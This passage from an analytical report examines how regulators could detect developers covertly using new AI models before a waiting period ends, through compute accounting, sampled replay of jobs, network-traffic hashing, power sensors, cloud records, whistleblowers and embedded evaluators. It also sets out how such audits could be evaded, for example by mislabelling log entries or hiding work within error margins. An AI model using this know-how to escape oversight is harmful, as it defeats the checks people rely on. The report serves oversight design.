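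### Why a weak signal mostly catches the innocent

Suppose developers finish 100 new models, and in five cases the developer secretly used the previous model early to help build the new one. A regulator investigates whenever a new model is much more capable than expected. This happens in three of the five breaches. It also happens in 19 of the other 95 cases (20%), because an honest developer may have found a better training method or bought more chips.

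With these invented numbers, the regulator would open 22 investigations, and only three of them, or 14%, would concern a real breach. The signal has some value, since it raises the chance of a breach from 5% to 14%, but most suspicions would still be false because honest developers are so much more common. The same problem occurs in practice. The sudden jump at Mythos, for example, came from a company that had openly described its internal use of the model.

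Adding a second weak signal helps only if it has different causes from the first. If quick releases also followed 60% of breaches and 20% of honest cases, and were unrelated to jumps in capability, requiring both signals would raise the share of correct suspicions to about 32%. But a better training method could easily cause both, so the second signal would add much less. A signal that honest developers rarely produce is more useful. If detailed complaints from employees followed three of the five breaches but only one of the 95 honest cases, three out of four suspicions based on them would be correct.

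The search for hidden data centres has the same difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A test that recognised every hidden site but wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones would produce about 3 to 13 false alarms among the large sites, which inspectors could check one by one, but 100 to 300 if it covered the small ones as well.

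A 14% chance of a breach could justify a confidential letter asking when training ended and what staff have used the model for, which would put little burden on an honest developer. It would not justify ordering a company to stop its research. After receiving the developer's answers, the regulator would have to check them against records of what the computers had been running.

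## Checking computing records for undeclared use

Every running copy of a model uses chip time, and a data centre has a fixed number of chips. If a developer could show that permitted work used all the available chip time, none would be left for a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues call this approach AI compute accounting. They prefer it to accounting for electricity or algorithms, which have more uses than AI chips do.

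Suppose that in the 60-day case the developer's records cover 91% of the available chip time, and an auditor is satisfied that another 7% was idle. The remaining 2% would be enough to run about 1,500 copies of the new model, since the developer's whole cluster could run about 77,000. The audit would therefore rule out a very large hidden deployment but not a modest one. To rule out a team using 100 copies, the auditor would have to bring the unexplained share below 0.13%.

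The entries also have to be true. If the records attribute the new model's work to the old one, the totals will still add up, and checking them will not reveal the undeclared use.

### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues took a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and adapted it to AI. They divide verification into four subgoals.

| Subgoal | In the 60-day case |
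|---|---|
| Declared work is truthfully described | Jobs recorded as the old model's really ran on the old model |
| Declared work complies with the rules | The new model did only safety testing during the 60 days |
| Known data centres do no undeclared work | No chip time is missing from the records |
| Nobody has undeclared hardware | The developer has no secret data centre |

Doing three of these tasks well achieves little if the auditor neglects the fourth. The search for secret data centres relies mostly on outside evidence. Compliance with a rule that requires a model to be safe can be very hard to judge, because someone has to measure the danger. A 60-day rule is simpler, because once the auditor knows which model did which job on which day, the only remaining question is whether the job was testing or real work.

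Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditing all of a company's computing is necessary, or at least highly desirable, even when a rule covers only one model. To confirm a delay in internal deployment, an auditor must check that no computing was hidden and that no internal job ran the restricted model, which means telling internal jobs apart from customers' jobs. Lifland has only medium confidence in the overall argument, but this part of it seems right. A regulator could rely on the new model's access log alone if the developer were honest, but the log would be little help if the developer were cheating, because it might omit the undeclared work.

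### How the accounts would work

Dean and Larsen have published the most detailed proposal for such accounts. It has four steps.

The company first logs every job. Each entry gives the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the period, and the person or account responsible. The log separates research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company itself, and monitoring of other jobs. For inference, it also records the model, the amount of text, whether the output feeds into training, and normally a transcript. If a model used internally launches an AI research job, the inference entry links to that job, and the job's entry identifies the AI agent that started it.

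These links would be very useful in the 60-day case. Suppose that on day 3 the new model repairs the successor's training code and starts an experiment to test the repair. An honest log would name the new model, give the date and link to the experiment, so an auditor could find the breach by starting from either the model or the experiment. To hide the work, the developer would have to falsify an entry or leave out a required one.

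In the second step, the company adds up the hours and classifies the jobs. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the company converts all hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities, meaning what the company's models can do. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, including spare machines, machines that were down, and new racks not yet in use.

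The third step is to publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In one invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of the computing power and 7% is idle. The disclosure would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not advancing capabilities. Projects that used more computing power would be more likely to be sampled, so a large one would be less likely to go unnoticed among hundreds of small ones.

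Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where misreporting carries a penalty. They would begin with the safety framework that California already requires, and move to financial filings or dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect executives and directors to check the figures much more carefully if they could be liable for errors. That would help with breaches that none of them decided on, such as when software automatically sends research jobs to a new model.

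### What a 6% error would leave room for

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to mislead the auditor. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, if companies and auditors adopted them. Nobody has built such a system, and Dean and Larsen write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

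If the error is 6% of all computing power, the developer in the earlier example could run about 23,000 copies of its new model within that margin, or about 4,600 with less efficient inference. AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July. A developer could therefore use a 6% error to hide at least half as much AI labour as Anthropic was openly using that week.

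The same error matters much less for the policy Dean and Larsen want, which would cap the share of computing that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, by a year. If the audit were wrong by six percentage points, the true share might be 21% when the company reported 15%, which would still be a large reduction from 64%.

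Accounts good enough to enforce a cap could still miss most breaches of a 60-day waiting period, unless the auditor can also tell which model did each job. A cap can tolerate some error because it limits a quantity, but a waiting period forbids a particular model from doing any research. A team running 100 copies of that model would break the rule while using only a fiftieth of the 6%.

### Checking a random sample

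No auditor could investigate every job at a company that processes millions of tokens a second, but a random sample can be surprisingly powerful. Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the auditor picks k records at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a true record. The probability that all k picks do so is (1 − f)^k, so the auditor finds at least one false record with probability

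1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 0.1% of records are misreported, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of detecting the misreporting (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). The total number of records doesn't affect this probability, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detecting misreporting takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of records misreported.

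In the 60-day case, 100 copies of the new model use about 0.13% of the cluster. If the developer attributed all the copies' work to the old model, and each record covered the same amount of computing, 3,200 checks would have about a 98% chance of finding a false record. An auditor who sampled only internal inference would need far fewer checks. If the developer gives 12% of its cluster to AI research assistants, the 100 copies account for about 1.1% of that work, and 300 checks would have a 96% chance of finding a false record.

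These calculations hold only if the auditor recognises every false record. If the auditor recognises only half, f is effectively halved, and the 98% falls to about 87%. Honest records can also fail a check. If a technical fault affects one record in 1,000, then 3,200 checks will produce about three failures at a company that has done nothing wrong. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival countries, gives the example of a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory. It recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, with the company disclosing more at each stage until they can tell whether it was an error or a deception.

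### Replaying a job

An inference record contains the input, the output and the name of the model. An auditor can check it by giving the same input to the named model and comparing the new output with the recorded one. For example, if a long piece of code is recorded as an older model's output, but that model produces something quite different from the same input, the record is probably false.

A model can give different outputs for the same input. It normally chooses each token partly at random, and chips can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. A tiny difference early in an answer can change everything after it. The company can reproduce the random choices by recording the random numbers it used. To reproduce the chips' results, it also has to record the hardware, the software and which requests the chips processed together.

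Engineers have made considerable progress on making inference reproducible. Cankaya and colleagues report that many fast inference systems already give identical results when these conditions are the same, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that does so for a large commercial model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes a working prototype for replaying inference, which Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented.

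Replaying a job requires the weights, which the company will not want to hand over. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes three ways around this. The company could replay the job inside an enclosure that the auditor controls, or the auditor could replay it inside an enclosure that the company controls. The company could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates mathematically, without revealing the data involved, that the company did a calculation correctly.

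Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order" for rival states such as the United States and China. A developer and its own government already share courts, confidentiality laws and inspectors, so they could probably agree on a secure room more easily.

### Work that is missing from the records

Random sampling can test whether a log's entries are true, but it can't show that the log is complete. If the developer never logged the new model's work on day 3, an auditor who draws from the log can't find it, even with three million checks. To check for missing entries, the auditor needs a list that the developer did not write, or an independent total to compare with the log.

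Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would produce such a list. It would sit on the connections between a data centre and the outside world, computing a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can recover the data from its hash. The device would send the auditor only the hashes, and the company would keep the data.

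Later, the auditor would choose a hash and ask the company to explain it. The company would send the original data to a secure facility, which would replay the work and recalculate the hash. A match would show that the company's account of that traffic was correct. If the company had left some traffic out of its records, the auditor would hold hashes that the company could not explain.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of data and each packet carries one token. The model gives one answer of 120 tokens and another of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the company must supply both requests to explain it. Larger batches would mean fewer hashes to store but more computing to repeat for each check. With one hash a month, the facility would have to repeat a month of computing to check anything.

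The company can confirm that only hashes reach the auditor by checking a copy of everything the device sends. It gets this copy from a passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre. Neither side has to trust a chip supplied by the other.

Very short messages would need extra protection, because an auditor could guess them by hashing every likely message and looking for a match. A specialised machine that computes 200 trillion hashes a second could test about 5 × 10²⁰ messages in a month. If each token has 1,000 plausible successors, that is about half of the 10²¹ possible seven-token messages. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message.

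The design works only if guards and sensors ensure that all traffic passes through the device, the company stores its data for as long as the rules require, and the facility can replay the work accurately. Cankaya and colleagues concentrate on inference for customers. Requests from staff in an office would cross the same boundary, but a model that works on experiments inside the data centre may send out very little. The device is meant to reveal the results of undeclared work as they leave, so an auditor would need other evidence about work whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues are designing further taps for the connections between chips.

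Nobody has built the complete device, but its parts are familiar. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar taps to record trading. A demonstration might cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Storing a year of outgoing text from a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost less than 1% as much as the data centre, even in a very wasteful format. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the text would fill 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives.

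### Measuring the chips directly

An auditor could also compare the records with physical measurements of the chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the electric current flowing to a chip with an external coil. The study recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, and fitted a statistical model to the permitted activities, idling and inference. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short segments recorded during forbidden training, including training that the operator had tried to disguise. When run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

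This is much better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 from power readings. But Kimpson tested whether forbidden training could be told apart from permitted inference. In the 60-day case, both the permitted and the forbidden work are inference, so the auditor needs to know which model is running. Two models might well draw current in measurably different patterns, especially if they differ in size, but this experiment doesn't show that.

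The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a monitor each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and an auditor could combine readings from many chips. Even so, a method that works well in a laboratory might need a lot of adjustment to work in a data centre. The method also depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work, because the statistical model learns what normal activity looks like from that recording.

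Baker and colleagues are cautious about using such sensors for small deployments, which could fall within the margin of error. Their proposals mainly cover work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They think security features built into chips, or taps on the connections between them, might eventually be precise enough to enforce rules on smaller uses.

### Why internal use is hard to classify

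A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and its code and data show its purpose. A customer's request comes from a paying account, and the customer could confirm sending it. Internal inference is harder to classify because the developer is both the supplier and the user. Dean and Larsen's category of internal inference includes safety evaluations, coding by AI agents and the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning, all of which look from the outside like a model producing text for its own company.

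The difference between evaluating a model and using it often lies in what people do with the output. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to fix a bug on day 3 of a waiting period, and the log lists the job as an evaluation. A replay would confirm that the new model produced the answer, and the transcript would show that it found the bug. To check whether the engineer kept the fix, an auditor would need the company's history of code changes as well as its computing records.

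Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely. They argue that the exact boundary isn't very important as long as no work on the permitted side can contribute much to capabilities. The rules for a waiting period could follow the same principle by listing the tests that staff may run on a new model and treating everything else as real work. The list would leave out some useful tests, so the regulator would need a quick way to approve additions.

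*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that auditors can learn little about whether a company runs only approved models from how its computing is split between training and inference. It therefore proposes that auditors collect evidence that identifies each job. Everything would be recorded, but only random samples would be examined later, so most of the evidence would never leave the company.

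Another approach is to check which model is running and ignore the purpose of the work. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes ways to verify that a set of chips is used only for inference from permitted models. In the 60-day case, the list of permitted models for the chips that serve research staff could exclude the new model. Safety testers would use the new model on a separate set of chips, under closer supervision. The auditor would then have to judge the purpose of a job only on this much smaller set.

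Lui warns against relying mainly on this approach. It works best during a pause in which nobody trains new models, but a developer under a 60-day rule would keep training them. The research chips also run experiments, which an inference-only check couldn't cover. The approach could simplify one part of the audit, but the developer would still have to account for the rest of its computing.

New cryptographic tools could make the list of permitted models easier to enforce. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers are obeying rules on the pace of AI. If every answer given to research staff came with a proof, an auditor could confirm, without replaying anything,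 that the old model had produced it. The auditor would still need a complete account of chip time to be sure that no other model was running, because the system would not cover answers given without a proof.

### What cloud providers know

When a developer rents computing power, the cloud provider has its own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers keep records for regulators and verify some of what their customers report. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and look for money laundering.

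Providers already collect much of the necessary information, partly for billing. Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably use it to estimate how much computing a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference, without looking at the customer's code or data. The information isn't enough to establish finer details, such as what kind of data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular evaluation, and it probably isn't enough to identify an internal model. On day 3 of the 60-day case, the provider would see inference both before and after the switch to the new model.

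The provider would mainly contribute an independent total of the developer's chip time. If it billed the developer for 100 million hours and the developer's log accounts for only 98 million, the developer has two million hours to explain. Data on how busy the machines were could also be used to check the developer's estimate of its idle time. Random samples can't provide either check.

However, some developers run their own data centres, so the computing provider and its customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues would still apply the rules to the part of the company that supplies the computing, but a regulator would no longer have records from an independent company. Separate companies can also have close commercial ties. Anthropic has partnerships with Amazon and Google, for instance, and a provider may be reluctant to report one of its most valuable customers. A legal duty to keep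 the records and produce them on request would help, since the provider wouldn't have to decide whether to report a customer.

### Cost and readiness

Some chips offer another option, confidential computing. The chip keeps its work encrypted and can issue a certificate showing which software and model it has loaded. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that users must trust the chip's manufacturer, and that current versions are generally impractical for the largest models, which need several terabytes of memory. The table compares this with the other methods as of December 2026.

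| Method | Cost | What outsiders learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited log of all jobs | Software, staff and auditors | Auditor sees job records, public sees totals | Detailed proposal |
| Cloud providers' records | Low, since billing data already exists | Type and amount of computing | Usable now for rented chips |
| Replaying sampled jobs | Depends on the number of checks | Little, if the enclosure is secure | Prototype |
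| Hashes of network traffic | Storage under 1% of the data centre's cost | Hashes only | Design |
| Current sensors | Sensors for the monitored chips | Coarse patterns of activity | Laboratory experiment |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Historically far more computing than the inference itself | Which model gave an answer | Prototype |
| Confidential computing | Built into some existing chips | Which software and model are loaded | Available, but not practical for the largest models |

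Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation, but the amount is falling quickly. Researchers at the May workshop thought that real-time proofs of a frontier model's answers could become practical in the coming years. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets two targets for the whole system. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and it should take weeks or months to install using parts that are already on sale.

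Opinions differ on how close these methods are to working. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that many agreements could be verified without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware, though others would need major investment. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not yet ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training would therefore probably require countries to shut down data centres at first, and the tools would later allow countries to restart them.

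These views can be reconciled, because much of the literature assumes that an entire government is trying to cheat and that its rival is trying to steal its models. A regulator checking a company in its own country has an easier task. It can demand original documents, question staff under oath and send inspectors without negotiating a treaty. Scher and Thiergart observe that such greater access can often make up for missing technology. A regulator with the necessary legal powers could probably begin with an audited log, the cloud provider's totals and a few hundred replayed jobs, and add better instruments as they become available.

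The pilots so far have tested only parts of this system. FlashProve deals with proofs of inference, Rinberg's prototype with replay, and Kimpson's experiment with physical measurement. Anthropic's one-week breakdown of its research computing in July came closest to the disclosure that Dean and Larsen want, but METR never finished checking how the company divides its computing. No frontier developer appears to have published a full account of its computing that an outside auditor has verified.

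Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get around the hardware-based methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the closest to ready. Staff can explain what a job was for as well as which model ran it.

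## Employees, auditors and evaluators inside the company

In the 60-day case, the researchers who used the new model early witnessed the breach and know whether a job logged as an evaluation really was one. A regulator can learn of the breach if a researcher reports it or an outsider working inside the company discovers it.

### Why witnesses might keep quiet

Suppose n people know about the breach, and each has the same independent probability, q, of reporting it within the 60 days. The probability that at least one of them reports it is

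1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each person who knows about a breach has an independent 2% chance of disclosing it, a breach known to 200 people has a 98% chance of coming out. With 50 people the chance is 64%, and with five it is 10%. A small trusted team is therefore more likely to keep the secret than a whole research department, although it will probably get less research out of the model.

The formula is too optimistic about large groups, because colleagues don't decide independently. They may all have heard the same manager explain why the work counts as testing, and they have usually signed the same confidentiality agreement. Many also own shares that could lose value if a regulator stopped the company's research. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped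 the practice and said it had never taken anyone's shares back.

Loyalty can also discourage reporting. Someone who joined a developer because it seemed more responsible than its rivals may think the world is safer if it stays ahead, even if that means breaking a rule. Staff at these companies do speak out, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* and the people who spoke to Mills show, but signing a statement alongside a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting one's own team.

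AI agents reduce the number of employees who could witness a covert deployment. If agents do most of the coding, a handful of people might direct work that once took fifty. Agents can leave detailed transcripts of their work, so an auditor with access to those transcripts could partly make up for the missing witnesses.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Nobody has data on how often developers hide their use of AI models, but economists have studied how fraud at large companies is discovered. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, journalists and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, for 7%.

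Financial rewards made a large difference. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of cases where the employee who reported the fraud was named, that person said the company had responded by firing them, pushing them out or changing their job significantly.

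California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC can pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases, but only for breaches of securities law. An engineer might qualify if the developer had falsely told investors that it was obeying the 60-day rule.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates how much fraud is never detected. It uses the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny from everyone else, so frauds already under way were more likely to be discovered.

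Suppose fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. Investigators found it about a third as often at the other companies, so ordinary scrutiny was about a third as likely to catch a fraud as the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients. The extra scrutiny can't have caught more than all the frauds, so ordinary scrutiny catches at most about a third. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

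A third may be too high an estimate for covert deployment. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and traders can make money by exposing false ones, but nobody outside a developer routinely sees which model its researchers use. On the other hand, many AI researchers care a great deal about safety and know journalists who would listen. Timing is a bigger difference, because an investor can benefit from learning about a fraud after two years, whereas a report on the 60-day case has to arrive within weeks for the regulator to prevent much of the research.

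### Which whistleblowers the law protects

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or other covered employees with the power to investigate. The developer may not retaliate against them for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform its officers and directors of the reports every quarter, except any who are accused of wrongdoing.

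In the 60-day case, the engineer who uses the new model to write code knows most about the breach, but may have no safety responsibilities and so may not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law fills much of this gap by protecting any employee who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. If the 60-day rule were law, the engineer could safely report the work on day 3. No such law exists today, so an engineer who thought the early use was dangerous would have much less protection.

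SB 53 does not protect contractors, although some have access to unreleased models, as data-labelling contractors did with Mythos Preview. Neither Californian law lists journalists or private evaluators, such as the embedded evaluators discussed below, among the people an employee may safely tell.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. As introduced, it would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the United States. They could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security even if the developer had broken no law, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

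The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. They can report directly to the authorities, and the EU AI Office has run an anonymous online channel since November 2025. Whistleblowers need only reasonable grounds to believe that their report is true and falls within the directive's scope. This helps because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal models, and employees shouldn't have to resolve that question before reporting.

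Legal protection is slow and comes after the fact. An employee who loses their job for reporting a covert deployment may have to spend years in court proving that the report was the reason. Anonymity helps less in a small team, because the details that make a report convincing may also identify its author.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that they allege OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports their warning that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on other staff. That could happen whichever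 account is true, because colleagues can't easily tell where the company draws the line between raising a concern and leaking a secret.

Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is a little too strong, since Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI did. It is closer to the truth for internal research, which has no outside victim. Of the sources discussed in this section, only an employee could reveal such work without any cooperation from management, but a regulator can't count on one coming forward.

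### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators have less to lose than employees, and their job is to report what they find. They can also observe a model during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

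METR had already tried a less intrusive arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR planned to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of tying it to product launches, so that it could cover models that may never go on sale. But METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information, and it relied on each company to identify its most capable model, so a company hiding a model could have named its next best one instead.

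Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) confirms that the company can't veto publication.

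OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would join a pilot: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Their terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators, but notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's promise and thinks the company may be retreating from it.

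| Evaluator | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | No company veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, records and researchers | Whether models try to undermine safeguards in training, tests or internal use | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
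| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a study of monitoring may follow | Independent reports, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Editorial control, but redactions and no results on internal-only models |
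| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

None of these evaluators has an announced power to stop a developer from using a model. At OpenAI, each investigates an agreed subject, and none is assigned to check when staff started using each model or what they used it for. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest because its scope includes internal deployment. But it examines whether models misbehave during internal use, so an obedient model that helped with forbidden research could pass.

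OpenAI's evaluators also have limited contact with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

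This restriction makes it much harder to find a breach that managers want to hide. In the 60-day case, an engineer who wanted to tell an evaluator about day 3 would first have to tell the company about the conversation. Even if an approved employee told Apollo the same thing, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Mowshowitz quotes a useful safeguard from Apollo's terms, which allow Apollo to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That might at least prompt a regulator to ask.

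The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious obstacle to detecting covert deployment, because a covert deployment would use those models. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Giving the committee those findings could expose a breach that a research manager hid, but would not reliably expose one that the company's leaders had agreed to conceal. A right to inform the regulator in confidence would address this weakness without revealing commercial secrets to the public.

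METR's position at Anthropic is better, but an evaluator with an ordinary employee's access might not find out about a model that managers had restricted to 20 people, because most employees wouldn't know about it. Six evaluators also can't follow every project. To search for a restricted model, they would need lists of who has access to each model, records of what the chips are running, and permission to interview anyone in private.

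### What METR learned from the August risk report

METR's assessment at Anthropic was an early test of what an evaluator with high access can add to a company's own documents. METR saw both versions of the company's August risk report, and only the private one acknowledged that AI might have more than doubled the pace of research.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR still suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

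The public statement was defensible but understated the acceleration. The difference mattered because a factor of two was close to an early warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy, and METR thought the company's models might already have crossed that threshold.

METR found the discrepancy by comparing two documents that Anthropic had written and supplied. The public version was simpler and more reassuring than the one Anthropic gave METR. This comparison was valuable, but it didn't test whether METR could find something that Anthropic had left out of both. In the 60-day case, a dishonest developer would also omit the work on day 3 from the private report.

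Reviewers with less access can also correct a company's claims. In May, METR published its original review of Anthropic's February risk report alongside an updated review that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make in response. Outsiders can often spot weak reasoning from the text alone, so they need much less access to criticise an argument than to discover a missing fact.

METR's review of the August report appeared on 5 November, at least 66 days later, which would be too late to stop a breach of a 60-day rule. Readers also had to take much of the assessment on trust because of Anthropic's redactions, although METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. A regulator with the right to read the full version could judge the assessment much better.

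Evaluators can find problems that a company hasn't described to them, if it lets them look. In a three-week exercise described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. For example, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when testing began. But OpenAI had invited the researchers to search for weaknesses, and a company hiding a breach would have no reason to help evaluators look for it.

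### Auditors chosen by the companies

More outsiders may soon have some access. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an external auditor, set up an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

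All of this is voluntary. The commitments set no date by which the auditor must finish any work, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with one. Each company hires its own auditor, and Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. An auditor could therefore check the new internal controls thoroughly without asking whether staff were using an undeclared model.

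Financial auditors, who do have detailed standards, exposed only 10% of the frauds in the American study. Part of the difficulty is that the company they audit normally chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, plants hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it.

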